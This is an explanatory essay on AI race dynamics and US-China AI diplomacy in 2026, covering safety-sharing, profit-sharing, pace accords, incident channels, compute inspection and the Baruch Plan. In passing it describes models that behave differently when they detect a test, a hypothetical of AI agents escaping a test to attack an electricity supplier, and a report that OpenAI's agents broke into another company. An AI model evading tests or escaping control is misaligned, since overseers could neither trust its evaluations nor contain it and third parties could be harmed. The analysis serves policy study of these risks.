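Some safety methods also make a better product, so publishing them can help rivals compete. In 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 it had trained on people's judgments of the model's answers, partly to make it more truthful and less harmful. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

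A small change to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how publishing a safety method can make safety easier to maintain but also shrink the leader's lead. In the original model, the leader can sustain a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by its rival's enmity. Suppose Alder, the leader, invents and publishes a method that halves the capability a team gives up for safety. Alder can now sustain 2Δ/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. But if the method also improves the product of its rival, Birch, enough to halve Alder's lead, the safety level stays at 0.4.

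In this version of the model, Alder would be even safer if it kept the method secret, because precautions would then slow Birch more than they slowed Alder. With the same numbers, Alder could be completely safe. But the model counts only disasters that the winner causes. If Birch's system could also escape and cause harm even if Birch lost the race, Alder would have a strong reason to share the method.

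Sharing methods for testing or containing a model probably helps a rival's product less than sharing methods for training one. *China Daily*'s "Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue" (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who suggested that the United States and China exchange techniques for judging the risk of losing control. He also mentioned models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and test environments secure enough to hold them. Learning to build a more secure test environment wouldn't give a government a more capable model. The case for sharing tests of dangerous skills is less clear, because a good measure of hacking ability also helps anyone who wants to train a model that is better at hacking.

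### Sharing profits

An agreement to give away part of the winner's profits can make the race safer by lowering enmity, but only if companies sign it. Bova and colleagues work out when companies would want to sign.

In the race where Alder leads by 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 60%, suppose each company regards giving away the whole prize as 20% as bad as a disaster. If both promise to give away about 65% of the prize, Alder can justify being completely safe.

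| | No agreement | Winner gives away 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 60% | 0% |
| Alder's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Birch's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Alder gains by giving away most of the prize because without the agreement it would probably win nothing. For the same reason, Bova and colleagues find that companies are usually more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. A leader that is far enough ahead to be completely safe has no reason to join. The contract can be written to take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company benefits from it without accepting its obligations.

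The promise to pay is weakest after the race. Until then, the signatories gain from keeping the agreement because it makes disaster less likely. Once Alder has won safely, it would be richer if it didn't pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. Two American companies could at least sue each other in an American court, but no court could make the United States or China hand over two thirds of the gains from AI. A share of the money also wouldn't protect China from the military power that its leaders may fear most.

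### Promises about pace

In July 2026, employees of AI companies argued for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can embarrass their managers or resign, but a letter from them doesn't commit a company to anything.

In September, Amodei, who can make commitments on Anthropic's behalf, published an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI developers, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down on its own.

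In a race, evaluators take up some of a company's time and reduce its privacy, but slowing down could mean losing first place. Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. They may need the government's permission even if they trust each other.

Evaluators could still make a later agreement on pace easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slow pace only if each can see whether the other is speeding up. An evaluator inside Alder could see whether Alder was speeding up, but this would help Birch only if Alder's contract allowed the evaluator to report it.

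On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Signatories are more likely to comply because they can do so without losing ground to each other, but this also makes the accord less ambitious.

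Chinese companies didn't sign it, and some prominent Chinese experts oppose a limit on pace. Amodei and Altman published essays on 30 November urging more caution. According to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, Gao Wen argued at a later forum in Hong Kong that China shouldn't hold back its AI industry unnecessarily. Gao, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, wanted limits only on systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals.

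Another speaker, Gong Ke, recommended treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. These experts don't speak for the Chinese government, but their position leaves room for an agreement with no terms about the speed of development. If developers in both countries had to pass the same tests before using a new system, neither country could get ahead by skipping them, and only developers with dangerous systems would have to wait.

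### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

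A warning channel between the United States and China would let them tell each other about AI accidents without sharing the technology. Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American company and attack a Chinese electricity supplier. Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick warning would help both countries, whichever of them led the race, so each has a reason to send one.

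But a warning also reveals to a rival that a competitor has lost control of a system, and perhaps what that system can do. Governments may prefer to keep quiet, and the agreement makes that easy. The White House fact sheet doesn't define what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it's unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Kyle Chan told a Brookings event that the two governments could start with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, and build on that.

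Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, described a somewhat larger plan on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the United States and China to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. The exchange would let the rivals share safety methods but wouldn't require either country to use them.

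Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its new chip rule. They pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

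China's account was more cautious. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons, but Bessent's version of the promise covers more kinds of military action.

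The American and Chinese governments have a reason to keep their promise of human control over military AI even if they don't trust each other, because neither wants to lose control of its own weapons. But outsiders could not easily catch either one breaking it, since an attack that a commander approved after a two-second glance looks the same from a distance as one that nobody approved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

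The two governments announced no limits on how fast either may develop AI. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump said on 20 November that the countries could work together on safeguards, but repeated his view that whoever wins in AI wins. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), read this as an attempt to manage risks jointly while the United States kept its advantage.

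The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the Brookings event that arms control wasn't yet a suitable model for such talks. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control would need.

### What inspectors would have to check

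If the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would first have to know where the chips were. Sales and import records help, and satellite photographs can reveal a very large data centre, but a smaller one is easier to miss. Ten thousand chips could complete a training run of that size in four months. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the servers and cooling, they would need 14 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that much demand, but it couldn't tell from the amount alone whether the customer was training AI or running a factory.

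Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Under the common rule in Gan's model, each laboratory uses only 0.06% of its compute for research into more capable models, which is 600 chips for a company with a million. If the company secretly used 6,000, more than 99% of its chips would still be doing permitted work, and an inspector who only counted chips and measured electricity would not notice the violation.

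Researchers have proposed ways to monitor AI development more closely. Chips could keep records of their work that owners can't easily alter. Developers could log each large training run, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the run to check whether they get the same result. Rival governments don't yet use these methods on each other. They would also need to account for nearly all the chips, since a log from a declared data centre doesn't cover work done in an undeclared one.

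Inspections might also come too late. A company with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days if every chip ran perfectly. Inspectors who visited every three months might discover the violation only after the company had finished the model and copied its weights elsewhere.

The same limit would also allow more capable systems over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, after two years a developer could achieve with 10²⁶ operations what had taken eight times as many. To hold capabilities steady, the two governments would have to lower the limit to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and they would first have to agree on how fast methods were improving.

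Close inspection can also reveal what the inspected country wants to hide. A Chinese inspector at an American company's data centre might learn how the company trains its models, and an American inspector in China might learn where to aim an attack. Both countries would therefore want inspections that proved compliance without revealing much else.

Testing finished models avoids some of these problems but can't replace checks on training, because a developer can hide a model from the testers, and a model that can detect a test may behave better than it would in use. With current methods, governments could verify a halt to building very large data centres more easily than a limit on training inside them. Such a halt would slow later growth but do little about the chips companies already have.

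### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs in return for international inspections. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the US government, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect all countries for violations. No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

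The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and controls would follow. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto.

Each side wanted the steps taken in an order that protected it from being cheated by the other. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own atomic programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anybody could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in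 August 1949.

The disagreement over order may not have been decisive. Stalin had set up an urgent bomb programme in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan that stopped it. But the order gave each government a good reason to refuse the other's proposal, even if both wanted to avoid an atomic arms race.

The same problem could arise with AI. The United States might ask China to open its data centres to inspectors first and promise to relax the chip controls later. China would then have revealed its capabilities while it still lacked chips. If China asked the United States to relax the controls first, American officials would fear that Chinese developers would take the chips and then refuse the inspectors.

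AI today differs from atomic weapons in 1946 in several ways, some of which make an agreement easier. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1946, whereas China already has strong AI models and is months behind. A freeze would leave China slightly behind rather than defenceless. The United States would also give up less, since it could lose a lead of a few months anyway.

Unlike a stored bomb, AI can also escape control and harm the country that built it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another American company. A government that took loss of control seriously enough would want to restrain its own developers whether or not a rival did the same. The United States had no comparable reason to give up its bombs alone.

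Other differences between AI and nuclear weapons make an agreement on AI harder. Uranium had few civilian uses in 1946, so an authority could hope to control it from the mine onwards, but ordinary businesses use AI chips every day. A country could also destroy a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy of the weights on a disk, which it couldn't do with a bomb. And while the US government owned its bombs, private companies own the leading American models, so a president would have to bind them by law before promising other countries that they would show restraint.

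Negotiators could reduce the problem of who goes first by dividing the exchange into small steps. If two countries each gave up their advantage in ten equal parts, either could gain only a tenth of the total by cheating at any one step. Baruch also proposed stages, but the United States would have kept its bombs until late in the process.

Rented compute would suit such an exchange better than chips, because a seller can't take back a chip that is already in China. The United States could license a Chinese company to rent a limited amount of compute in a third country each time China opened another data centre to inspectors, and stop the rental if the inspections stopped. The company would keep any model it had already trained, so the first rentals would have to be small enough for the United States to accept that risk.
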